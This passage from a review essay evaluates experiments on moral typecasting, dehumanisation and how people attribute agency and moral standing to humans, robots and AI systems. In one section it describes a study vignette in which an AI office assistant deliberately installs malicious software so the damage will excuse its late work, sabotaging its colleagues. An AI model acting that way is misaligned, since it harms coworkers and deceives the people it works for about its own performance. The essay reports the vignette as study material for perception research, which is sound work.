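Arico argues that these experiments do not show that the two roles exclude each other or that one perception causally affects the other. He says the differences arguably come from confounding features of the characters, which vary along with moral agency and could produce the results by themselves.

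He is right about exclusion, since seeing somebody as an agent changed the pain ratings by only a fraction of a point. His objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that agents seem somewhat less sensitive.

The point about confounding features is more damaging, and the obvious confound is toughness. Jeffrey leads a protest against his boss, fires a dissenter, walks out on a restaurant bill and plants cocaine on a rival. The pilot flies into war zones. All of this takes nerve, and participants may have assumed that a person with nerve is less bothered by hot coffee or a scraped hand. If so, they were making a guess about character that isn't specific to morality.

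Gray and Wegner's best answer is Study 4a, where Jeffrey took the lead in both stories but seemed less sensitive only in the one involving a moral offence. Although his behaviour seemed equally intentional in both stories, leaving without paying takes more nerve than booking a flight because it is risky. Nerve is a less obvious explanation for Study 3a, where the two men differed genetically in their sensitivity to pain and participants judged their responsibility. Even there, participants might have guessed that the man who feels less pain was the bolder thief and had talked the other one into it.

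A better test would vary how morally significant someone's actions are while keeping their apparent toughness constant. For example, some participants could read about a timid clerk who quietly falsifies safety records, and others about an equally timid clerk who files them correctly. If people still thought a burn would hurt the dishonest clerk less, toughness would be a poor explanation.

### One large replication and one that never reported

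Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated Study 1a with 8,002 participants in *Many Labs 2*, a project that re-ran more than 20 published findings at many sites. They chose the culprit's responsibility as the main test and analysed intention and pain as secondary results. In the table, d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Rating (1 to 7) | 2009: adult | 2009: child | 2009: d | Replication: adult | Replication: child | Replication: d |
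|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit's responsibility | 5.29 | 3.86 | 0.80 | 5.41 | 3.77 | 0.95 |
| Culprit's intention | 4.05 | 3.07 | 0.53 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 0.50 |
| Victim's pain | 4.63 | 5.76 | 0.85 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 0.62 |

All three differences replicated, and the main one was slightly larger than in 2009. Some other findings in the project did much worse. For example, an earlier experiment had suggested that people find cleaning products more desirable after copying out a story about unethical behaviour, but the effect fell from d = 1.02 to zero in the replication.

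So the 2009 result is solid, but few people would have doubted that adults seem more responsible than small children. (Klein and colleagues call the child a baby, although he was five in the original.) The larger sample doesn't fix the problems with the design, so *Many Labs 2* provides no evidence that seeing someone as more of a moral agent makes them seem less of a moral patient.

The replication atlas run by FORRT, an open-science group, records *Many Labs 2* as a successful replication of Gray and Wegner's paper and lists no other. Someone who saw only that entry could easily conclude that typecasting itself had replicated.

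A more useful attempt was under way in Hong Kong in 2020. In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao planned an extension and direct replications of several of the 2009 experiments with larger samples. It was to be a registered report, meaning that a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before anyone collects data, so researchers can't quietly drop a disappointing result. The abstract has blanks for the sample size and findings.

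On a poster for the same project, Xiao gave the reasons for it. The original studies had samples too small to detect effects of this size reliably, and many of the measures were single questions. Gray and Wegner had also not thoroughly tested their claim that typecasting works equally for good and bad people, so Xiao added further conditions. Xiao also planned to test whether the effect extends to groups. The poster included the claim that nobody had replicated the work, but *Many Labs 2* had repeated Study 1a, so the claim is true only of the other experiments. No results from the Hong Kong project seem to have been published, so there is apparently still no direct replication of the experiments with Michael and Jeffrey, the train or the pain pills.

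### Victims, doctors and women

Researchers have also applied typecasting to other human cases. Gray and Wegner reported in *To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero—Be a Victim* (2011) that past victimhood reduced how much people blamed wrongdoers, but past heroism didn't. People may treat hardship as a mitigating circumstance, as a judge might after hearing about a defendant's violent childhood, which would reduce blame without typecasting. The finding about heroes is harder to explain without typecasting. If blame depended mainly on how much people liked or admired someone, they should have blamed heroes less too.

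Doctors help people for a living, so typecasting predicts that others will overlook their suffering. *Doctors are seen as Godlike* (Goranson, Sheeran and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 681 Americans about the minds of doctors, patients, other workers and God. Respondents rated doctors equal to God in their capacity to think, plan, remember and control themselves. The researchers also report that people think doctors can ignore their own physical and mental health problems, and warn that this belief could lead to neglect of doctors who need help.

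That would be a serious practical consequence, but these ratings concern agency as a dimension of mind more than moral agency. Because medical training is difficult and doctors work long shifts around blood and grief, people could reasonably conclude that doctors are clever and hardened without considering whether they do good. Comparing an emergency doctor with a cosmetic surgeon would help separate the two explanations, since both have the training but most people would probably give the emergency doctor more moral credit.

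Research on gender examines who gets cast as victim or perpetrator in the first place. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (Graso and Reynolds, 2024) summarises experiments that Reynolds and other colleagues published in 2020. After reading about someone being harmed, with no mention of the victim's sex, participants more often remembered the victim as female than as male. Other participants watched videos of animated triangles interacting. They were more likely to classify a triangle as female the more they saw it as a victim, and as male the more they saw it as a perpetrator.

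These results show that people associate men with the role of perpetrator and women with the role of victim, which is unsurprising given that men commit most physical violence. They don't show that seeing a man as a perpetrator makes his pain seem milder. Graso and Reynolds argue that people should find it harder to recognise men's suffering because the two roles are mutually exclusive, but they rely on the 2009 paper for the claim that the roles exclude each other.

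Graso and Reynolds do cite evidence that people are more protective of women. In one experiment, participants gave up more money to spare a woman painful shocks than to spare a man. Graso and Reynolds consider four explanations: typecasting, evolution, actual rates of violence and cultural change. One study in their review found that people's preference for saving a woman's life over a man's disappears when both are past middle age. An evolutionary account based on childbearing predicts this, but typecasting would predict it only if people also stopped seeing older men as likely perpetrators or older women as likely victims.

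## The view that bad conduct lowers agency and standing together

Typecasting treats heroes and villains alike, since both are moral agents, but the dehumanisation account distinguishes between them. On this account, people who learn that a man robs strangers start to see him as irrational and out of control, and they care less about what happens to him. If he fed strangers instead, his perceived agency and moral standing would both stay high.

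Both accounts predict that a wrongdoer's interests will count for less, so evidence of this can't decide between them. They differ about the wrongdoer's agency and about benefactors:

| Account | Wrongdoer's agency | Wrongdoer's patiency or standing | Benefactor's agency | Benefactor's patiency or standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typecasting | higher | lower | higher | lower |
| Dehumanisation | lower | lower | unchanged or higher | unchanged or higher |

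Khamitov and colleagues quote Gray as writing in 2010 that people who do moral deeds, good or bad, "are perceived as relatively higher in agency and lower in experience". This stronger claim answers a defender of typecasting who might object that Gray and Wegner's earlier experiments measured blame and intention, and did not test whether wrongdoers seem better at planning or thinking.

### Six experiments on harmful people and companies

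Khamitov and colleagues tested the two accounts in six online experiments with a total of 542 American adults. The 60 participants in Study 1 read about John, who is 23. Some read that he spends his nights mugging people, often leaving them injured, and cheats on his girlfriend. Others read that he spends his nights providing food and shelter and is loyal to his girlfriend. The rest read only that he works in retail.

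Participants rated John's agency on seven statements based on the 2007 mind survey, for example that he can make plans and work towards goals. They also answered five questions about his moral standing, such as how wrong it would be to harm him and how important it would be to protect him. Both scales ran from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings and effect sizes for this study and three later ones. The effect size, partial η², is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the difference between the characters explains. By convention, .01 is small and .14 is large.

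| Study | Targets, from best conduct to worst | Agency | Partial η² | Standing | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charity giver, shop worker, mugger | 5.95, 5.06, 3.35 | .59 | 6.12, 5.89, 4.02 | .43 |
| 2b | Animal shelter volunteer, perfume seller, hot-sauce prankster | 5.29, 5.65, 4.44 | .20 | 6.06, 6.03, 4.46 | .29 |
| 3 | Makers of less harmful, unspecified and more harmful cigarettes | 4.79, 4.19, 4.03 | .08 | 4.81, 4.96, 4.07 | .08 |
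| 4 | Teacher, fraudster, bus hijacker | 5.86, 4.14, 3.60 | .53 | 6.33, 4.13, 3.94 | .35 |

In every study, the worst-behaved target had the lowest agency and standing. The charity giver fits typecasting as poorly as the mugger does. He is more of a moral agent than the shop worker, so under typecasting people should have seen him as less of a patient, but they thought he deserved just as much protection.

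Dislike could explain much of this. In Study 2a, 96 people read about a taxi driver who spends his evenings torturing stray cats and dogs, delivering meals to the needy or practising the guitar. Ratings of his harmfulness and likeability were strongly negatively correlated (r = −.90). After the researchers adjusted for likeability, the torturer still scored lower on agency than the other two, but the differences in moral standing were no longer reliable.

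For Study 2b, Khamitov and colleagues tried to invent a likeable wrongdoer. David is a witty vegetarian who enjoys it when meat-eaters suffer, and he secretly puts very spicy sauce in their burgers. Participants still liked him less (2.58 out of 7) than a shelter volunteer whose friends find him annoying (3.76). When the researchers entered ratings of harmfulness and likeability into one analysis, harmfulness predicted agency but likeability didn't. That favours their account, but the two ratings were still strongly correlated, and harmfulness had an advantage because the researchers measured it with six questions and likeability with only one.

 

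The agency scale has a bigger problem, carried over from the 2007 survey. Three of its seven statements concern telling right from wrong, restraining impulses and understanding other people's feelings, so a mugger's low score partly restates that he behaves badly. The fraudster in Study 4 stole about $127,000 from six clients over more than two years, which takes planning and a good memory. People probably didn't think a schoolteacher was much better at either, so the gap of 1.72 points between them may be due in large part to the moral statements. Study 2a also included six traits with less moral content, such as "tenacious" and "energetic". After the adjustment for likeability, the animal torturer scored clearly below the man who delivers meals on these traits, but not reliably below the guitarist.

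The cigarette study avoids some of these problems, because the company does the same thing in each version and only the harm varies. But a company that makes a less harmful cigarette may also seem cleverer. Agency and standing didn't rise and fall together here either. The company whose cigarettes had no stated level of harm scored close to the worst company on agency and close to the best one on standing.

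### Does lower agency explain lower standing?

Khamitov and colleagues also argue that wrongdoers lose standing because they lose agency. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of conduct on standing into an indirect effect through agency and a direct effect, which is the remainder. In the indirect effect, worse conduct goes with lower agency ratings, which go with lower standing. In Study 1, each step from charity giver to shop worker to mugger lowered standing by 0.48 points through agency and by 0.63 points directly, so the indirect effect was about 43% of the total. In the next four studies, it ranged from about 20% of the total for the cigarette companies to about 80% for the taxi driver.

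These figures don't establish which judgment comes first. Participants rated agency and standing in the same short survey, and the researchers changed only the target's conduct. A participant who had already decided that a mugger deserves no protection might therefore rate his self-control lower too.

Study 5 examined why people deny agency to wrongdoers. Its 114 participants read that John mugs someone, either for fun or because he needs money for food. The victim is either a gang member or the participant's own mother. If people infer a lack of agency from senseless behaviour, they should rate John's agency lower when he mugs for fun. If they deny him agency to justify punishing him, they should rate it lower when the victim is their mother.

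The results fit the inference explanation better. Participants rated John's agency at 3.26 when he mugged for fun and 3.79 when he was hungry, a fairly small effect (partial η² = .04). They wanted revenge much more when the victim was their mother (5.33 against 3.34), but who the victim was made no reliable difference to their ratings of John's agency (partial η² = .001).

Participants rated the mugger's moral standing at 3.57 when he mugged their mother and 4.79 when he mugged a gang member (partial η² = .13). The victim's identity affected his standing more than his motive did, and it did so without lowering his perceived agency. Participants also saw the man who mugged their mother as less human on a broader scale covering traits such as warmth and refinement. So the wish to punish can lower someone's standing, and even dehumanise him, without changing his perceived ability to think and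 plan.

### How much of this counts against typecasting?

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that doing harm makes people seem more mentally capable. They are weaker evidence against the claim Gray and Wegner tested, which was about blame and pain, because an impulsive mugger can still seem fully to blame.

Moral standing also differs from sensitivity to pain. Someone may think hitting a mugger is less wrong because he deserves it, without thinking the blow would hurt him less. People could also expect a charity worker to bear pain well and still think it very wrong to hurt him.

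Khamitov and colleagues accept that typecasting might still hold for wrongdoers' patiency alone. But they suggest that a cruel man may seem to feel less because he seems callous, rather than because people see him as a moral agent. This is plausible for villains, but it can't explain why participants in 2009 gave more imaginary pain to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to people with ordinary jobs.

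### Harmful robots

One item on the dehumanisation scale in these studies is whether a person seemed "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Robots have little warmth to lose, but people credit them with some agency, which bad conduct could still lower. Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*.

In Experiment 1, 125 people read about a robot that cares for an elderly man. When he trips, the robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants attributed less agency (partial η² = .05) and less consciousness (.04) to the attacking robot, but about the same capacity for experience.

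The researchers called the attack intentional harm, but participants mostly didn't see it that way. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated the attack 2.86 on average and the failure to help 2.40. Many of them may have pictured a malfunction. A broken robot can't control its actions, so it would score low on agency even if nobody thought it had a bad character.

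In Experiment 2, 112 participants saw still images of a robot attacking a falling man with a bat, reaching out to him or not reacting. Perceived agency didn't reliably differ between the three. For experience, the helpful robot scored 3.39, the attacker 2.67 and the unresponsive robot 2.42. Helping made the robot seem more able to feel, which is the opposite of what typecasting predicts, while attacking did not make it seem less able to feel than doing nothing. However, Swiderska and Küster point out that the helpful robot's face may have looked afraid for the man, and a frightened face suggests feeling even without a helpful act.

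The 129 people in Experiment 3 watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an elderly man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. They rated the kicker lower than the helper on agency (partial η² = .16), consciousness (.13) and experience (.06), and these gaps were about as large for robots as for humans. They also rated the kick as clearly intentional (6.30 out of 7), so a malfunction is a less likely explanation this time. But the experiment had no neutral version, so the kick may have lowered the ratings or the help may have raised them.

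Swiderska and Küster conclude that their results consistently favour dehumanisation over typecasting. That is a little strong, because a gap between good and bad robots shows that people care whether conduct is good or bad, but doesn't rule out a separate effect of moral agency. Detecting that effect requires a neutral robot for comparison, which only Experiment 2 had. In that experiment, people saw neither the attacker nor the helper as having more agency than the neutral robot.

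The features that make a robot seem to have a mind may also differ from those that make people want to protect it. In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) showed each of 160 people one of five online videos. Four featured Boston Dynamics robots, either the humanoid Atlas or the dog-like Spot, and the fifth showed a Roomba vacuum. People hit or kicked the robots in some videos, but no robot did anything wrong, so the study doesn't test the effect of bad conduct. The researchers suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities do more than appearance to make a robot seem to have a mind, while appearance may attract more compassion and protection. If so, a robot's perceived mind and its standing need not change together.

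### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, compared an AI and a human who do the same thing at work. In the immoral version, an assistant downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse its late work. Its colleagues' work suffers, and many get scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and everyone carries on as usual.

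Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do various bad things and various good things, which the researchers call negative and positive moral agency. Both ratings measure expected conduct, so they are closer to judgments of moral character than of the capacity for right and wrong. A third scale measured moral patiency with statements about how the assistant deserves to be treated, for example with respect.

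Study 1 had 720 participants and an unnamed chatbot or human assistant. The sabotage raised negative moral agency and lowered positive moral agency and patiency for both. Some of the printed averages for patiency conflict with the text, so Study 2 is a safer guide to the size of the effect. Its 684 participants read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either human or artificial:

| Rating of Ezal (1 to 7) | AI: neutral | AI: immoral | Human: neutral | Human: immoral |
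|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative moral agency | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Positive moral agency | 4.71 | 3.16 | 4.97 | 2.70 |
| Moral patiency | 4.89 | 3.64 | 6.45 | 4.76 |

Patiency fell by 1.69 points for the human and 1.25 for the AI, but the human started higher. Measured from the bottom of the scale, each lost a little under a third of its starting score, so people may have penalised the two in roughly equal proportion.

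Both accounts can explain this fall in patiency. On the typecasting account, sabotage made Ezal more of a moral agent and therefore less of a patient, while on the dehumanisation account, it revealed a bad character and Ezal lost standing as a result. Both can also explain the research on humans that Manoli and colleagues cite, in which people withheld sympathy from those who had behaved immorally, even when their suffering was unrelated to what they had done.

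Testing how people see an AI that does something admirable would distinguish the two accounts. Suppose Ezal finds a fault that would have cost its colleagues a week's work and fixes it without being asked. Typecasting predicts that people will attribute less patiency to this Ezal than to the neutral one, while the dehumanisation account predicts that they will attribute at least as much. Manoli and colleagues did not include this condition but suggest it for future research. The closest existing test in these studies is the helpful robot in Swiderska and Küster's second experiment. That result counts against typecasting, though the caveat about the robot's face applies.

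### Judging all AIs by one

Manoli and colleagues also asked whether one assistant's misconduct changes how people see others of its kind, an effect they call moral spillover. In Study 1, reading about the saboteur lowered the perceived patiency of chatbot assistants in general from 3.82 to 3.45, and that of human personal assistants from 5.89 to 5.53.

In Study 2, the researchers instead asked about AIs and humans in general. After reading about the AI saboteur, people rated AIs in general higher on negative moral agency (3.61 against 2.51) and lower on patiency (3.65 against 4.28). Reading about the human saboteur did not reliably change ratings of humans in general. The double standard in the title refers to this difference. It applies only to the groups, since participants judged the AI version of Ezal slightly less harshly than the human one.

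The researchers suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another and humans as varied, though they didn't test this explanation. People also know many humans, so a story about one bad human assistant adds almost nothing to what they know about humanity, while the same story about an AI could be a large part of what they know about AI assistants. The difference in spillover was very small for patiency (partial η² rounds to zero) and larger for negative moral agency (.04).

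Spillover to other AIs doesn't favour either account much. Those AIs did nothing in the story, so they neither acted as agents nor showed bad character. Either account can explain the spillover only if people treat one AI as representative of the rest.

### Are victims seen as better people?

Jordan and Kouchaki (2021), in *Virtuous victims*, found that being robbed changes how moral a person seems, even if that person behaves no differently. They ran 17 experiments with a total of 9,676 participants. In the story they used most, Sarah has classmates over to study, and one of them, Gabrielle, looks something up on Sarah's iPad. Some participants read only this, while others also read that Gabrielle later breaks in and steals the iPad.

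Sarah behaves the same way in both versions, but people rated her as more moral and more trustworthy when she was a victim. Across six stories, the average difference was about half a point on a nine-point scale. It was largest for a victim of rape, at about one point, and too small to be reliable in a story about unwanted sexual advances at a party.

Sympathy alone doesn't explain this, because Sarah seemed no more moral than usual when an earthquake or a stray cat destroyed the iPad. Jordan and Kouchaki propose that people often have reasons to help victims and punish those who wronged them, and that seeing victims as good motivates them to do so. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had publicly defended their company's brainstorming system, so drawing attention to a stolen idea would embarrass them. These participants saw the victim of the theft as no more moral than anyone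 else.

This need not contradict typecasting, even though it predicts that victims will earn less praise as well as less blame. Jordan and Kouchaki treat goodness as a separate question from passivity and blame, and they are right to do so, since people often call small children innocent while holding them responsible for very little.

The separation isn't complete, because calling someone moral usually gives them some credit. Participants' predictions about victims' behavior are more informative. They thought victims were no more likely than other people to do good deeds, such as volunteering as a tutor, and no less likely to do bad ones, such as spreading mean gossip. So the extra goodness people see in victims doesn't seem to be credit for expected behavior, and it is compatible with typecasting. However, if victims seemed less capable of moral action, one might expect people to predict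 fewer deeds of both kinds, and they didn't. In a combined analysis of four experiments, victims didn't seem less intelligent either. Neither result tests perceived agency directly, since a person can be able to do something without being likely to do it, and intelligence is only one part of agency.

People's better opinion of victims might also help explain why participants in Gray and Wegner's 2011 research blamed past victims less, but it doesn't explain why they didn't also blame past heroes less.

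## The view that perceived agency and patiency rise together

The other two accounts start from what someone has done, but this one starts from the more basic question of how much mind a thing has. On this view, any sign of mind, such as talking, planning or refusing an order, makes people more willing to think both that the thing can do right or wrong and that others can wrong it. Perceived moral agency and moral patiency should therefore rise and fall together.

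The account should matter most for machines, because people seriously doubt that machines have minds. Someone who hears that a robot refused a cruel order might well start to wonder whether it can think or feel, but nobody wonders this on hearing that a neighbour led a protest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot has a mind. She would rate its capacity to be wronged at 80 out of 100 if it has one and at zero if it doesn't, so her overall rating is 8. She then learns that the robot makes its own moral decisions, which raises her estimate of the chance to 20%. Even if typecasting also lowers the 80 to 70, her overall rating rises to 14. She is certain throughout that her neighbour has a mind, so the same typecasting effect lowers her rating of him from 80 to 70. If people reason like this, signs of moral agency could lower the perceived patiency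 of humans while raising that of machines.

### Mistreated robots and first impressions

Jaime Banks and two colleagues tested typecasting on robots in an online experiment published in 2022. Participants saw a robot on video and reacted to humans treating it morally or immorally. The more moral agency they attributed to the robot, the more moral patiency they attributed to it, which is the opposite of what typecasting predicts. This held for both moral and immoral treatment, and in all six moral domains tested: care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty.

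This is evidence against the correlation claim, at least for robots. It is weaker evidence against the causal claim, because some people may be more inclined than others to see robots as someone rather than something, and they would score a robot higher on both measures.

The choice of questions can also create part of the link between perceived agency and patiency. The 18 statements in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024), which Banks developed with Nicholas Bowman, include the claims that a robot should have its opinions considered and that people should help it achieve its goals. Anyone who agrees with these claims assumes that the robot has opinions and goals. A scale like this would correlate with perceived agency even if people's views on robot suffering did not.

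Results like these led Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (human-robot interaction), to propose that people who meet a robot for the first time take a mental shortcut. They form one quick impression of its mind, moral agency, moral patiency and trustworthiness instead of judging each separately.

In the first of three studies, 422 Americans read a claim that affirmed or denied one of the four qualities, such as a claim that the robot had no authentic intelligence. They then watched a humanoid robot called Ray introduce itself, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy. All four ratings were positively correlated with one another, with correlations between .17 and .51.

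Banks also found that affirming a quality produced higher ratings than denying one, and that it made no reliable difference which quality the claim was about. This is limited evidence that a claim about morality also changes beliefs about pain. Each claim had its largest effect on the quality it mentioned, and even if it had changed only that rating, affirmations would still have produced higher average ratings than denials across the whole sample. The correlations are better evidence for the shortcut, though the lower ones are fairly weak.

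The second study compared Ray with a woman who gave nearly the same speech in the same manner. The four judgments were slightly more consistent for the woman than for the robot (.86 against .80, where 1 is the maximum). Banks had predicted the opposite, since people have little practice in judging a robot's morals. So if people use a shortcut, it isn't specific to machines. Signs of mind may still have a larger effect on how people see machines, because consistency measures how closely ratings agree, not how much new information changes them.

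Some of the 400 participants in that study had first seen a mock magazine cover about good and decent robots. Their average rating of Ray across the four qualities was 2.99, compared with 2.83 for people who had seen a fashion cover. If praising robots' morals does make people see more mind in them generally, a headline apparently has only a small effect.

The pattern did not reappear in person. Forty-two students met either Ray or the woman in a laboratory, and for Ray none of the four ratings reliably correlated with any other. Quite a few students gave the robot a very low score for pain and a high one for mind or moral agency. With about 20 people per group, a correlation has to exceed roughly .4 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The students were also mostly studying information science, and many found Ray's hissing air-driven muscles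 and darting eyes unsettling. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people react to a machine in the room as they do to one on a screen.

### Chatbots, cars and chimpanzees

In a 2025 survey, Ladak and colleagues collected ratings of a much wider range of entities. The 26 entities were 14 AI systems and 12 others, including a rock, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each of the 975 American participants rated about half of them. Two questions measured moral agency and two measured moral patiency, all on a scale from 0 to 100. For agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

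A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest of any AI on moral agency, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee but far below a corporation and an adult human (94). ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. The AIs' moral patiency scores were lower and varied less, from 18 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 36 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, and all were below an ant's. The self-driving car was among the top four AIs for patiency, and ChatGPT was in the middle.

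The car is therefore near the top on both moral measures, but some other AIs scored high on one and low on the other. Jennie had the lowest perceived agency of the 14 AIs and the highest patiency. Cicero, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency and one of the lower patiency scores. Taken alone, these two AIs would seem to support typecasting.

The stronger evidence for the two rising together comes from comparing different people's ratings. Ladak and colleagues used regression models to estimate how moral ratings change with perceived agency when perceived experience stays the same, and the reverse. Their models allow each entity and each participant to have a different baseline, so the results mostly reflect disagreement about the same entity. For example, someone who thinks ChatGPT is better at planning than most people do will tend to think it is more wrong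 to harm it. The table shows how many points each moral rating rises when perceived agency or experience is ten points higher:

| Ten points more of | Moral agency: AIs | Moral agency: other entities | Moral patiency: AIs | Moral patiency: other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Experience | 1.0 | −0.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The link between agency and moral patiency is about twice as strong for AIs as for everything else. That fits the idea that people use agency as evidence of a mind when they are unsure whether something has one. With a cat, by contrast, people can judge that kicking it is wrong without knowing how well it plans. But this comparison was exploratory, and a separate model of the AIs alone gave a slightly smaller figure of 2.0.

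Planning ability still matters when the model holds perceived experience constant, which is puzzling if it matters only because it suggests a capacity to feel. Perhaps people think a being with goals deserves some consideration even if it feels nothing. Or the two questions about pain and pleasure, on which most AIs scored close to a rock, may have been too coarse to measure a vague suspicion that an AI has some inner experience.

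The car's high moral agency score may reflect how much damage a car can do, since the first question asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Ladak and colleagues suggest this explanation. It would also explain why Cicero, which people thought was good at planning, scored lower on moral agency than almost every other AI, since it plays a board game and has few chances to hurt anyone.

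### Which AI would it be worse to harm?

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint experiment to test whether signs of agency cause people to care more about a machine, which correlations can't show. In this method, which comes from market research, participants choose between two descriptions that vary at random on several features, and the researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice.

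The 1,163 American participants each made 13 choices between two artificial beings, picking the one that would be more morally wrong to harm. There were 11 features in all, and each participant saw seven of them. Every one of the 11 made a difference in the direction the researchers predicted:

| Feature | Comparison | Increase in the chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | great extent v. not at all | 23.7 |
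| Expresses emotions | great extent v. not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | great extent v. not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | great extent v. not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | human-like v. none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | great extent v. not at all | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | great extent v. not at all | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | great extent v. not at all | 10.6 |
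| Runs a complex program | great extent v. not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | great extent v. somewhat | 8.4 |
| Purpose | companionship v. other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Autonomy, described to participants as behaving without the need for human control, had one of the smaller effects, but it was clearly positive. Acting on moral judgments had the largest estimated effect, although it was not reliably larger than the effect of expressing emotion. It was about twice the effect of trying to avoid damage, even though avoiding damage is arguably a more direct sign that something can suffer.

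These percentages probably exaggerate how much people care, because a participant who thinks harming any machine is fine still has to pick one, and has only the listed features to go on. But the forced comparison doesn't explain why people leaned one way rather than the other, just as it didn't with Michael and Jeffrey in 2009. Here, they leaned towards protecting the more autonomous and more moral machine.

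Ladak and colleagues explain the large effect of moral judgment differently. They point out that emotion expression, emotion recognition, cooperation and moral judgment all help an AI get on well with humans. Since people often see AI as a threat to their jobs, their identity or even their survival, they may extend moral consideration only to machines that seem to mean well.

If that is right, the result is due as much to good character as to signs of mind. "Behaves on the basis of moral judgments" sounds like a description of a good machine, and a good machine should also gain standing on the dehumanisation account. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed an AI that understands right and wrong but chooses wrong. People should think harming this AI is worse than harming a mindless one if any sign of mind raises patiency, but less bad if conduct is what counts. The closest evidence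 comes from the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, in which people saw less patiency in the office saboteur than in an assistant that did nothing wrong. So the simplest version of the account, on which signs of mind raise a machine's patiency whatever it does, is probably false.

### Corion the assistant

People often conflate acting independently with having feelings when they describe AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In pilot studies, 374 participants connected autonomy with independence and making decisions, and sentience mainly with feeling and awareness, but they associated free will with both.

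In the four main experiments, 2,702 American adults read about a fictional office assistant called Corion. In Experiment 1, Corion was either autonomous or not. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In Experiment 2, Corion was either sentient or not, and the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the two, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In all four experiments, participants then read that Corion's boss told the assistant it was getting the blame for a mistake and had to work overtime.

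Participants rated Corion's own autonomy, sentience and mind, but the questions about moral consideration and threat were about robots and AIs in general. Two scales measured moral consideration. The "moral treatment" scale included statements such as that robots and AIs deserve respect, and the "scope of justice" scale measured whether participants thought considerations of fairness apply to them. The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations (d). For Experiments 3 and 4, the figures are approximate conversions of the published F statistics. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

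| Rating of AIs in general | Exp. 1: autonomy | Exp. 2: sentience | Exp. 3: autonomy | Exp. 3: sentience | Exp. 4: autonomy | Exp. 4: sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral treatment | 0.44 | 0.24* | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Scope of justice | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14* | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.02* | 0.11 | 0.06* |

In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, autonomy usually raised moral consideration for AI and never lowered it. They conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did. That was true in Experiments 3 and 4, where each participant learned about both qualities. But in the first two experiments, autonomy had the larger effect on moral consideration, and sentience had a slightly larger effect on threat.

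The likely reason is that people who learn about one quality infer the other. In Experiment 2, reading that Corion was sentient made the assistant seem much more autonomous (d = 1.64), although the description did not call it autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience seemed threatening in that experiment because participants assumed autonomy came with it. When participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer reliably made AI seem more harmful.

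They also combined the four experiments and found average effects of d = 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Those averages cover seven outcomes, including how autonomous and sentient Corion seemed. The effects on moral consideration alone were much smaller, and in Experiment 4, the largest of the four, the effect of sentience was only slightly larger than that of autonomy.

The most relevant results for typecasting are the ratings of Corion's sentience, which included its capacity to feel pain. The autonomous Corion scored about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale in Experiment 1 (d = 1.30), though it should have scored lower if being more of an agent makes a thing seem less sensitive. When the description also said whether Corion was sentient, the effect was still positive but fell to about a quarter of a standard deviation. These results roughly fit the idea that people use autonomy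 as a clue to feeling and rely on it less when they have better information.

Some of that clue may have come from the wording, though. A machine that stops working to read about the wind sounds curious, and curiosity is close to desire, which the 2007 mind survey grouped under experience. A duller kind of autonomy, such as a thermostat adjusting itself without instructions, might suggest much less feeling.

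In Experiment 4, autonomy also raised moral consideration more when Corion was not sentient than when it was, a small but reliable interaction on both measures (partial η² = .01). The published F statistics imply that the increase in moral treatment was between four and five times as large without sentience. For scope of justice, adding autonomy to a sentient Corion made almost no difference. Moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither quality, and it was not reliably higher with both than with only one.

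This suggests that people mainly want some reason to think a mind is present, and that a second reason adds little. Unlike most machines, the sentient Corion also started with a score for feeling that was high enough to fall. Even so, autonomy didn't reliably reduce moral consideration, and it made Corion seem slightly more sentient.

### Is this the wrong kind of agency?

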